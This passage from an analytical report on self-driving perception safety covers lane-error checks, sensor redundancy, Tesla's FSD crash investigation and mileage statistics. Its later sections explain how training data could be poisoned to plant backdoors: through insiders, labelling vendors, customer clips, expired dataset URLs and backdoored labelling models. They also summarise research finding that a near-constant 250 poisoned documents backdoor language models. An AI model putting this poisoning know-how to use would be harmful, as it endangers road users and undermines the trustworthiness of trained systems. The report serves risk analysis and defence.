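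Lane width gives another test. If the software accepts widths from 3.2 to 4.0 m, a 3.6 m lane fails when one detected boundary shifts outward by 0.6 m. Curvature gives a third test, because a car following a bend of radius R at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R. At 30 m/s, a radius of 300 m requires 3 m/s², which is a lot for a motorway. A radius of 100 m would require 9 m/s², so a detected line that bends that tightly is almost certainly wrong.

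The table applies these tests to some illustrative errors. The last column assumes an up-to-date map and a tolerance of 0.4 m.

| Error | Jump between frames | Lane width | Curvature | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One boundary jumps 0.6 m outward | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Both boundaries jump 0.6 m the same way | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Both boundaries drift 0.6 m the same way | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
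| A gentle right-hand bend looks like a gentle left-hand one from the start | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Both boundaries drift 0.3 m the same way | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A car without a detailed map therefore has little protection against an error that is smooth and shaped like a real lane. The gore at Mountain View resembled a lane for part of its length, because it widened from a point until its edges were about a lane's width apart. A test for parallel edges might have exposed the error, but real lanes also widen at exits, so a strict test would flag them too.

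Waymo adds a separate AI-based system that checks every path the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block one that breaks a limit or risks a collision. This should stop a violent swerve, whatever caused it. A gentle path along the wrong line is harder to catch, because recognizing the danger requires correct information about where the right line is. Waymo calls the system independent but does not specify whether it has its own perception of the road.

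### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose a car has two channels for finding its lane, and each fails dangerously in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

or once in 100 million hours. Now suppose that a share β of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables both at once. With p standing for 1/10,000, the chance of a joint failure becomes

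βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term soon outweighs the second:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both channels fail once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million hours |
| 0.01% | 50 million hours |
| 0.1% | 9.1 million hours |
| 1% | 990,000 hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |

If one failure in 100 has a common cause, the second channel makes the car about 99 times as reliable as one channel would, instead of the 10,000 times expected if the channels failed independently. Reducing either channel's other failures then achieves almost nothing, so engineers have to find and remove the common cause.

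A shared cause can make joint failures more likely without disabling both channels every time. Suppose all failures happen in heavy snow, which makes up 1% of driving hours, and each channel fails in one snowy hour out of 100. Each still fails once in 10,000 hours overall. But if they fail independently within the snow, they fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of all driving hours, or once in a million hours.

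Redundancy is also attractive because it seems to reduce the testing needed. Showing with 95% confidence that a channel fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, by the sampling rule given earlier. Showing directly that a whole car fails less than once in 100 million hours would take about 300 million hours. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, makes a similar argument in *AV safety demands true redundancy*, contrasting tens of thousands of hours of validation data for separate subsystems with millions for a combined one.

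Short, separate tests of the two channels reduce the driving needed only if the channels fail independently, and those tests cannot show that they do. To show by driving alone that the channels fail together less than once in a million hours, a company needs about 3 million hours with both running and no joint failure. Engineers can instead check the design for common causes of failure, such as a power supply, a clock or a set of labels that both channels use.

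### When two sensors learn from the same labels

Labelling camera images and lidar data separately is expensive. It is cheaper to mark each object or lane line once, in three dimensions, and have software copy the label into every sensor's data. But if that label is wrong, two networks that use different sensors can be trained on the same error.

At the exits where annotators followed the wrong line in 55% of the images, a camera network that picks the most likely line is always wrong, and so is a lidar network trained on the same annotations. Because the two networks agree, the car assigns more confidence to the wrong line. If these exits account for a tenth of each channel's failures, β is 10% and both channels fail together about once in 100,000 hours. A map drawn by the same annotators or labelling software would be a third source supporting the wrong line.

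Public data contains faults that could spread in this way. For example, any network trained on the mistimed boxes in Argoverse 2 learns their displacement, whichever sensor it uses. Poisoned labels could carry over too, if both sensors can detect the trigger. Cameras and lidar can both detect a traffic cone, but a thin patch of mud is much less noticeable to lidar.

Some checks don't use labels, so labelling errors cannot affect them. Radar measures speed from the change in frequency of its echo, and a simple rule can brake for anything solid that lidar measures in the car's path. Such rules are crude and may make the car brake for a drifting plastic bag.

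### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, explained why in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*: "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR, so radar was turned off." SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of useful information relative to interference. Musk added that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks made sense as the only general solution.

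The first part of this argument is serious. When two sensors disagree, the software may use a noisy reading instead of a correct one. For example, a strong radar echo from an overhead sign may make the car brake unnecessarily. Tesla also claimed, as Thubron reported in *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*, that its camera-only cars had matched or improved on the radar-equipped ones. The comparison with humans is weaker, since human drivers also crash in fog and glare.

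Tesla has answered the objection about glare with what it calls direct photon-counting. In April 2025 it stated that this technique eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. FSD is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's most advanced Level 2 system. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes broader claims, including Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

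IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports that Tesla trained its camera-only system on more than 1.5 petabytes of video, supplemented with radar data and human labels. The radar data could help the camera network learn to estimate distance and speed, but a consistent radar error could also have carried over into those estimates.

Waymo takes the opposite view: "Cameras are incredible, but they aren't enough." Waymo (2026) says the lidar and radar in its sixth-generation system maintain perception when rain, dirt or ice limits a camera's view. The company also fits the cameras with cleaning systems and uses short-range lidar to add accurate distances to their images.

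Waymo cites its 200 million driverless miles as proof that safe automated driving at scale needs more than cameras. Those miles show what its combination of sensors can do, but not how much each sensor contributed, because Waymo did not drive a matching set with cameras alone.

Mobileye's design is in between. In its *True Redundancy*, cameras are the backbone of the car, and a radar and lidar subsystem increases the average time between failures. Mobileye built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. It objects to calling sensors redundant when each detects only some elements of the scene and the software merges them into one picture, so it requires the camera subsystem and the radar and lidar subsystem each to detect everything and build a complete model of the surroundings.

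Separate models make it easier to find out which channel is wrong, but merging the raw data early makes it possible to detect objects when the evidence from the camera and the lidar is too faint for either to detect them alone. Mobileye's separation protects against errors in shared labels only if the company also keeps the annotations separate.

### Monitors for unfamiliar and degraded images

A car can also monitor whether its camera-based perception is reliable. Some monitors, such as SMIRK's anomaly detector, look for images unlike the training data. SMIRK's detector also rejected many real pedestrians. It would defend poorly against poisoning if its developers trained it on the same poisoned images, because images containing the trigger would then resemble its training data.

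Another kind looks for degraded images, blurred by fog or washed out by the sun. Tesla introduced one, called a degradation detection system, when it began removing radar. It is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

NHTSA is investigating its performance. In October 2024, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, described in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3,203,754 Teslas. By then it had identified nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian and another that injured someone.

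In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed other crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's analysis indicated that the update "may have affected 3 of the 9" crashes if the cars had been running it. "Affected" would include a crash that still happened after an earlier warning. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

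These findings concern a possible defect, and NHTSA has not reached a final decision. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not give a crash rate, and the true number of crashes may be higher because Tesla's records have gaps. NHTSA was also examining six more recent incidents. None of this proves that radar would have prevented the crashes, although radar works better than cameras in dust and glare.

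EA26002 concerns poor visibility. The case is relevant to the argument over datasets because it involves a monitor that was supposed to work when perception failed. NHTSA does not allege that anyone corrupted Tesla's training data or that wrong labels caused the crashes. But the monitor can also have data problems, and NHTSA has asked how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test it.

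In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of its 24 questions. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that the agency had closed the investigation or that Tesla had recalled cars because of it.

### Stopping safely

When a monitor raises an alarm in a car at Level 3 or above, the usual last resort is to slow down and stop, on the hard shoulder if possible. At 30 m/s, braking at a moderate 3 m/s² takes 10 seconds and 150 m. The car still has to steer while braking, and if it keeps a heading error of 1 degree for the whole distance, it drifts 150 × sin 1°, or about 2.6 m, sideways. To stop safely, it therefore needs to steer by something other than the lane lines that caused the alarm, such as a map or the last path that passed every check.

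False alarms limit how sensitive the monitors can be. At 20 frames a second, the software checks 72,000 frames an hour, so one false alarm per million frames would stop the car about every 14 hours. An unexpected stop on a motorway is itself dangerous. Engineers can require several suspicious frames in a row before the car reacts, but five frames take a quarter of a second, which is most of the time it takes a car with a 5-degree heading error to leave its lane.

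### The driver as the last safeguard

At Level 2, the driver is the last safeguard. In the Mountain View logs, the driver reacted within two seconds on two earlier drives but did not react at all in the 5.9 seconds before the crash. These times come from one man who already knew about the problem at that spot, so they are not typical. The average reaction time in Sato and Chen's work was 2.5 seconds.

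Compared with the drift times given earlier, all of these reactions are slow:

| Time before the driver corrects | Sideways drift at 1 degree | Sideways drift at 5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1.0 m | 5.2 m |
| 2.5 seconds | 1.3 m | 6.5 m |
| 5.9 seconds | 3.1 m | 15.4 m |

A car that starts 0.9 m from the line crosses it in every case before a driver with a two-second reaction time responds. At 1 degree, the driver is only slightly late and may need just a small correction. At 5 degrees, the car has crossed the entire next lane by then.

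But crossing a line does not always cause a crash. At Mountain View, the car was fully inside the gore almost four seconds before the impact. A driver who reacted then would have had a chance to brake or steer back. If another car had been alongside, the driver would not have had that time. A driver is a much better safeguard against a slow drift in open space than against a sudden swerve in traffic.

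A warning helps only if it arrives early and the driver notices it. In 2024, Tesla changed its alert for degraded FSD from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why and requested any studies of how quickly drivers react. The agency has also questioned what Tesla tells its customers. In a 2025 letter to Tesla, Tanya Topka, who heads the agency's defects office, quoted a statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention". When a user asked whether he could text while driving with a later version, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

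Good automation can weaken this safeguard, because people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a possible example from 13 October 2026, when a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed from the car's data that FSD was on.

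The driver and the monitor can also fail for the same reason. In fog or glare, a person may see little more than the camera does, and a driver who gets no alert may assume the car is working properly. Multiplying the monitor's failure rate by the driver's would therefore underestimate how often both fail together.

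## The view that the driving record is the proof

Some developers would judge labels and safeguards by how the car drives. They hold that a data fault matters only if it makes the car drive badly. If it does, they argue, the fault will show up as a crash, a driver taking over or a failure in simulation, and the developer can then find the cause and retrain the network.

### The retraining loop

The data flywheel puts this idea into practice. When a driver takes over because the car has followed the wrong line at a motorway exit, the car sends the developer a clip. Engineers search their stored video for similar exits, and annotators correct or add labels before the developer retrains the network and releases it.

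At Tesla, hundreds of annotators in Utah label clips of good and bad driving and escalate problems to engineers, according to Reuters (2026), which interviewed nine former annotators and a former engineer. Waymo automates more of the search for poor driving. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "Critic" model that flags it in more than 100 million autonomous miles. Waymo feeds those cases into a simulator, where its software learns by trial and error.

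The earlier CULane example shows why the loop appeals to developers. Of its 889 exit images, 489 had wrong labels. An auditor picking training images at random would check about 180 to find each mislabelled one, while a single report from the road would direct the auditor to the exits. Annotators would then have to correct only 45 labels to bring the share of wrong ones below half, and a network that picks the most likely line would switch to the right one. Adding 90 correctly labelled exit images would have the same effect.

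Advocates also argue that a fixed dataset specification covers only the conditions its writers thought of, while new ones keep arising in traffic. A map of driver takeovers can show which exits the network handles badly, which a requirement for 10,000 images cannot do. On this view, more driving produces better data, and Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla was aiming for 10 billion supervised miles to make unsupervised driving safe.

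The loop corrects only the errors that someone notices and decides to pursue. Former employees told Reuters that Tesla's managers often started labelling projects after news reports or social media posts. One project began with a video of light reflecting off a passenger's watch and blinding a camera. Speeding appeared regularly in the clips, but engineers treated it as a low priority. The loop may also stop too early. After 45 corrections the car behaves properly at the exit, but 444 wrong labels remain, and a small change in the data could put them back in the majority.

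### How many miles are enough

The sampling rule for labels also works for miles. Americans die on the road at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If an automated car had the same rate, its chance of driving m miles without a death would be

e^(−1.09m / 100,000,000)

A developer needs about 275 million miles without a death to claim a lower death rate than the average with 95% confidence, a figure Kalra and Paddock published in 2016. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

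A modest improvement takes far longer to demonstrate. Over 5 billion miles, average driving would lead to 54.5 deaths and a car 20% safer would lead to 43.6. Chance typically moves the second count by its square root, about 6.6, so the gap of 10.9 is barely enough for 95% confidence.

Measuring the rate of a more frequent event takes fewer miles. The first three human rates below count vehicles in crashes on city streets where Waymo operates. The last is the national death rate.

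| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with a reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Developers therefore tend to rely on counts of injuries and airbag deployments. This is reasonable if the faults that cause minor crashes also cause fatal ones, but a lane error at motorway speed might cause few minor crashes before it kills someone.

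### The driverless record

Waymo reports on its Safety Impact page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its own researchers did the analysis, using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. They counted crashes regardless of fault. They compared Waymo with human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

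| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. In the first row, its researchers raised the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. They did not adjust the human rate in the other two rows, which probably favours the human drivers.

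A car that followed a wrong line off the road would usually have a single-vehicle crash. Human drivers would have had 54 such crashes with an airbag deployment, and Waymo had none. That is strong evidence about the whole car, but Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and maps, so the result is little evidence of the quality of the camera labels. The human benchmark also leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, so a fault at motorway exits would barely affect these figures. Quartz (2026) reports a related criticism from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

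Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. In July 2026 the company claimed 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Leaving aside what counts as notable, a human driver with the injury rate in the table would have a 24% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash.

In October Tesla claimed zero injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles since January, excluding miles with a safety monitor on board, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI. A newsletter critical of Tesla disputes the claim. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) found 24 driverless crashes in federal filings through September, including one that put someone in hospital, and estimated the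 distance at nearly 2 million miles.

Even the critic's count is compatible with a good injury record. One injury crash in 2 million miles supports, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 2.4 per million miles, which is lower than Waymo's human benchmark of 3.25 for Austin. But that comparison assumes similar roads, and AutoGuide describes Tesla's service as limited to low-speed streets and parking lots. Former employees also told Reuters that annotators had spent months preparing the software for the small Austin zone, so it may not perform as well elsewhere. Two or three million miles are too few to support any claim about serious injuries.

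### The supervised record

Tesla has far more miles with a driver supervising, but the crash record from those miles reflects the car and the driver together. If FSD steers toward a barrier and the driver corrects it, the crash count misses the error. Counting interventions would reveal more of these errors, although drivers differ in how early they take over.

Tesla's own analysis counts major collisions in North America over the 12 months to early 2026. These are broadly collisions severe enough to deploy an airbag. The first two figures below come from Teslarati (2026), and the others come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

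| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| FSD with a supervising driver | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 855,000 |
| US average, as estimated by Tesla | 660,000 |

FSD looks eight times as safe as the US average but only 2.4 times as safe as a manually driven Tesla with features such as automatic emergency braking. Reuters found several faults in the comparison with the average. Tesla compared crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars with crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, which are often milder. When a former NHTSA statistician used airbag crashes for both groups, an earlier claim of ten times as safe fell to about three times. The average American vehicle is also older than the average Tesla (12.8 years compared with 4.1) and lacks many recent safety features.

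Tesla answers that the towing data match its definition of a major collision better than the other federal databases do. It admits that differences in reporting could skew the average either way, and it considers the comparison with manually driven Teslas the most valid one.

That comparison has a weakness too, because drivers choose when to switch FSD on. If they switch it off when the road gets difficult, the hardest miles count as manual driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European approval, covers about 1.9 billion North American FSD miles in 2025. It reports 40–69% fewer major collisions than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation.

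Tesla's first European figures have the same problem. From 10 April to 26 July 2026, FSD had no motorway collisions in 26.0 million miles across five countries, according to EVwire (2026). Manually driven Teslas had 88 in 266.8 million miles, a rate that would produce about 8.6 in the distance FSD covered. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but drivers' choices could account for part of it. zecar advises caution until a third party has verified the data.

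### Crashes missing from the count

A driving record is reliable only if the developer can identify the crashes that belong in it. During its investigation of FSD in poor visibility, NHTSA reported that Tesla had described "internal data and labeling limitations" that prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes these limitations could have led to under-reporting of the relevant crashes during parts of the period it examined.

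These labels describe crash records rather than training images, and NHTSA did not estimate how many crashes were missed. Missing reports alone would erase FSD's advantage over manually driven Teslas only if Tesla had overlooked about 59% of major collisions with FSD on and none of those with it off. That seems unlikely, but a single missing injury report would disprove a claim of zero injuries. Missed crashes would also hinder retraining, because engineers cannot correct the training labels that contributed to a crash they have not identified.

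Definitions can also leave crashes out. Tesla counts a crash if FSD was on or had switched off within the previous five seconds, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. Outsiders have trouble checking the result because companies can redact their filings. Hill and Parkinson (2026) also raise this problem in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

### What an update does to earlier miles

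Retraining changes the network's internal numbers, so every update weakens the evidence gathered before it. Most behaviour may stay the same, but miles driven before the update cannot show which behaviour did. Former annotators told Reuters that each FSD update improved some behaviours and worsened others. Screens in the Utah office displayed the miles between driver interventions, and one employee recalled that the number "would go up and down like the stock market".

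Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few for each release. Pooling can hide a bad update. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is based on about 182 crashes. If a new release then drove 10 million miles no more safely than a human, it would have about 38 injury crashes, but the pooled rate would rise only to 0.78, still 79% below the human benchmark.

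Restarting the count with each release is stricter but slow. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or roughly 4 million a week. At that pace, a release would need less than two days without an injury crash to support a claim about injuries, about four weeks for serious injuries and more than a year for deaths. A developer that updates its software every month would never run one release long enough to support the claim about deaths.

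Waymo does not treat its driving record as sufficient proof. It evaluates each new release against set criteria before putting it on the road and explains in a safety case why it considers the risk acceptable. It then uses crash figures to check that process. This is more defensible than relying on past miles alone, but it means that much of the proof comes from evidence gathered before release, including evidence about the training data.

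### Faults that mileage cannot reveal

Whether a data fault shows up on the road depends on how often the car meets the scene that causes it:

| How often the scene occurs | Expected encounters in 271 million miles |
|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 miles | 271,000 |
| Once in 10 million miles | 27 |
| Once in 1 billion miles | 0.27 |
| Only when someone arranges it | 0 |

A labelling error that affects an ordinary type of exit belongs in the first row, and the fleet would expose it within days. In the third row, the car has a 76% chance of never encountering the scene.

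A backdoor whose trigger does not occur by chance belongs in the last row. A poisoned car and a sound one would then be equally likely to have a clean record, so a clean record, even over a billion miles, is no evidence that a car is sound rather than poisoned. More driving can expose a backdoor triggered by ordinary mud, but an attacker has good reason to choose a rarer trigger.

The mileage calculation also assumes that future driving will resemble past driving. Someone who places a trigger on the road breaks that assumption by choosing where and when the fault appears. Many cars with the same release could then fail on one day, after years without any sign of the fault. Engineers could retrain the network after the first crash if they recognised the trigger as the cause, but that would be too late to prevent the harm already done.

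Simulation lets developers test dangerous scenes without waiting for them to happen on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers involved with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But reconstructions of past crashes would not include a trigger that affects only a poisoned network, so a simulation would expose the backdoor only if someone happened to add the right object.

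## Whether corrupted data can reach a production training set

A backdoor is dangerous only if someone can plant it, and sceptics doubt that many people can. In the published attacks, researchers assume that the attacker already has access to the training data or process. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the whole training process, and Han and colleagues assume one inside a data vendor or labelling firm. None of these researchers had to get a doctored image past a carmaker's staff.

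The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) supports the sceptics on one point, noting in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the finished model receives. For a car, the second requirement is easy to meet, because anyone can put two traffic cones on a road. The dispute is about whether an attacker could control the training data, and the answer depends a good deal on who the attacker is.

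### Employees and labelling firms

Employees have the most direct access. An annotator can move a lane line, a team leader can change the labelling rule for every motorway exit, and an engineer who can write to the storage system can alter labels after review. Engineers also control the training software, which NIST lists as a separate capability because altered code can install a backdoor even if every file in the dataset is sound. That code often includes open-source libraries from outside the company. Tesla has hundreds of annotators in Utah, according to Reuters, so many people can have some access. None of the attack studies tested a carmaker's access controls, so they cannot show whether one of those people could make such a change unnoticed.

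Outside labelling firms also have access to the data. Han and colleagues note that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, has warned of backdoors in automated driving.

How much a dishonest firm could do depends on what it sends back to the carmaker. The cone attack changed the images as well as the labels. If the carmaker keeps its own copy of every image and accepts only lane coordinates from the firm, the firm cannot add cones to the training images. Nor can it make a different scene appear when an image is resized, because that attack also requires altering the original.

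The firm could still mislabel pictures that already contain an unusual object. Liao and colleagues found cone-like shapes in 129 clean images. To make those shapes a trigger for a network that picks the most likely line, the firm would have to mislabel at least 65 of the images, because the network would also learn from the correctly labelled ones. That is harder than planting 20 new images, but not impossible. A vendor that supplies the images as well as the labels could simply plant new ones.

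Han and colleagues concede that an attack using visibly wrong labels works only if the developer cannot inspect the training images by hand, for instance because there are too many. The sceptics' case is therefore stronger for small, carefully reviewed datasets than for the very large ones that carmakers are building.

### What a customer's car can send

Customers' cars supply much of the new data. Abbaspour and colleagues mention Tesla's billions of supervised miles, and also Rivian, an American electric vehicle maker that trains its driving models on lidar data from its customers' cars.

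A car's owner controls what the camera sees but usually not how annotators label the footage. Someone could drive past the same arrangement of cones a hundred times, but honest annotators would mark the true lane line in each clip, and the network would learn to ignore the cones. NIST calls attacks without control of the labels more realistic but says they typically need more poisoned examples.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, avoided this obstacle by assuming that car users label the objects in the data they upload. Their poisoned detector missed a vehicle on the road when a common object, such as a cardboard box, served as the trigger. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in some tests on a public dataset, while accuracy on clean data fell by less than 10%. Their assumption does not fit Tesla,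 where paid annotators label the clips.

End-to-end training removes part of this protection. When a model learns to imitate the path a driver took, the driver supplies the label by steering. An owner who swerved at every pair of cones would upload images of the trigger already labeled with the wrong path. NIST describes a similar weakness in industrial plants, where engineers often retrain attack detectors on data from the running plant. An attacker can imitate faulty sensor signals during retraining so the detector later misses a real attack.

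The owner must still get the clips chosen for training. Developers search for unusual scenes and odd driving, and a staged swerve past the cones has both, so it is more likely to be chosen than it would be at random. If a developer instead kept one clip in 10,000 at random, an illustrative figure, the owner would need about 200,000 staged drives to place 20 poisoned clips. However, a clip chosen for being unusual also gets a closer look, and Tesla's annotators sort good driving from bad.

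### Downloads, labelling models and synthetic scenes

Anyone who can alter a public dataset before developers download it could corrupt their training data. Zhang and colleagues write in their lidar study that many developers and self-driving companies train on public datasets such as KITTI and nuScenes, but they do not name a production car whose perception system was trained on one.

The cheapest known attack on public data targets image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain, describes the attack. When a website's owner lets its address expire, someone else can buy the address and put different images there. Buying enough addresses to poison a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one large dataset. Driving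 datasets usually include the image files themselves, so this attack is more likely to reach a car through a general-purpose model trained on web images.

Such models now help label driving data. Abbaspour and colleagues report that the labelling platform Encord includes SAM2, a pretrained model that outlines objects, and that the chipmaker Nvidia has released a set of open "teacher" models for developing driving systems. If someone had planted a backdoor in a model like these, the model would label ordinary images correctly but mislabel any image containing the trigger. The carmaker's own software would then add more wrong labels as the dataset grew, so the attacker would not have to plant images one at a time.

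Retraining a downloaded model does not reliably remove a backdoor. NIST describes "latent" backdoors that survive retraining of only the last few layers on clean data. The stop-sign backdoor also survived retraining, although it became much weaker. The NSA therefore advises companies to ask a model's developer which data it used and to be cautious if the developer cannot give assurances.

Makers of synthetic scenes can supply both the picture and its label, so an intruder there could change both together. *BadDreamer* tested a related route, in which the attacker could add a small number of poisoned videos to the data for fine-tuning a world model, but could not alter the labels for the car's actions or the software that makes its decisions. The attack still affected the planned path, and a carmaker that inspected only the planner's own training data would have found nothing wrong. *BadDreamer*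 does not show whether scenes from a poisoned generator would also plant a backdoor in a separate lane detector.

The sceptics are largely right about an outsider with only a car and an internet connection, but their argument is much weaker for employees, data vendors and suppliers of labelling models, who would not have to break in.

### Whether larger datasets need more poison

An attacker's access to the training data matters less if a few corrupted images are enough. Han and colleagues' attack succeeded with 20 corrupted images in a set of 3,626, but it was unclear whether a set of 616,000 would require thousands or only dozens.

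A simplified model shows why the number might stay the same. Suppose the network's response to the trigger starts at zero, and each training step on a poisoned image closes 2% of the gap to the response the attacker wants. After k such steps, the response has reached

1 − 0.98ᵏ

of its full strength, which is 33% after 20 steps, 87% after 100 and 99% after 250. The number of clean images does not appear in the formula. They do not contain the trigger, so training on them gives the network no direct reason to change its response to it.

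In a real network, training on clean images can still weaken the learned response, because the network uses the same parameters for many purposes. If the poisoned images are far enough apart in the training sequence, the response can weaken faster than the network learns it, and then the share of poisoned images matters again.

The best evidence that an attacker needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the training set, comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest test so far, by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to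 produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. However, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They caution that they tested only a narrow set of behaviours, and that more complex ones may need more poisoned examples.

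This does not settle the matter for cars. A lane detector is far smaller than a language model and learns to place lines in a picture. The closest result for images is older. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained a model to match pictures with their captions. They added a small patterned square to some pictures, gave those pictures misleading captions and varied the size of the dataset:

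| Poisoned images | Dataset | Share poisoned | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50,000 | 0.6% | Strong |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | About as strong |
| 75 | 1 million | 0.0075% | Strong |
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | Weaker |

The last row fits the idea of wear. Above some minimum number of poisoned images, the size of the dataset hardly mattered, but 75 poisoned images were no longer enough once there were two or three million clean ones. "Strong" here means that the model treated any two pictures with the square as unusually similar, which is not the same as a successful attack. In a separate test with 300 poisoned images among 3 million, the attack succeeded about half the time.

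Carlini and Terzis point out that an attacker who can write labels directly has an easier task than one who can only write captions, so poisoning a lane detector might take fewer images than poisoning a model trained on captions. But they concede that getting those images into a dataset that people review is difficult, whereas nobody reviews most web collections.

Other vision studies give mixed evidence on whether the share of poisoned data matters. *SoK* (2023), a comparison of backdoors in image classifiers, found that the size of the trigger mattered more than the share of poisoned images. The share was almost irrelevant with a large trigger, but raising it could help the attack a great deal with a small one. Larger networks were also easier to poison. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested three kinds of backdoor in a model that answers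 questions about pictures. They worked 57% to 100% of the time when 1% of the training data was poisoned, and never worked at 0.1%. Because the dataset stayed the same size, the number of poisoned examples also fell tenfold, so this result can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) is closer to driving, because its model turns camera views and instructions into robot movements. It replaced only five training demonstrations, but these were 1% of the 500 in the dataset.

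These results make it unsafe to assume that a backdoor needs a fixed percentage of the training data. They do not show that 20 images would be enough in a carmaker's training set. Twenty in 616,000 is 0.003%, close to the share at which Carlini and Terzis's 75 images began to fail. A few hundred seems a more cautious guess, though nobody has tested it on lane detection.

The NSA recommends adding clean data so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them, but the language-model results suggest that this would take an enormous amount of ordinary data. Correctly labelled pictures that contain the trigger would work far better, but the developer would have to know what the trigger was.

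### No confirmed case in these studies

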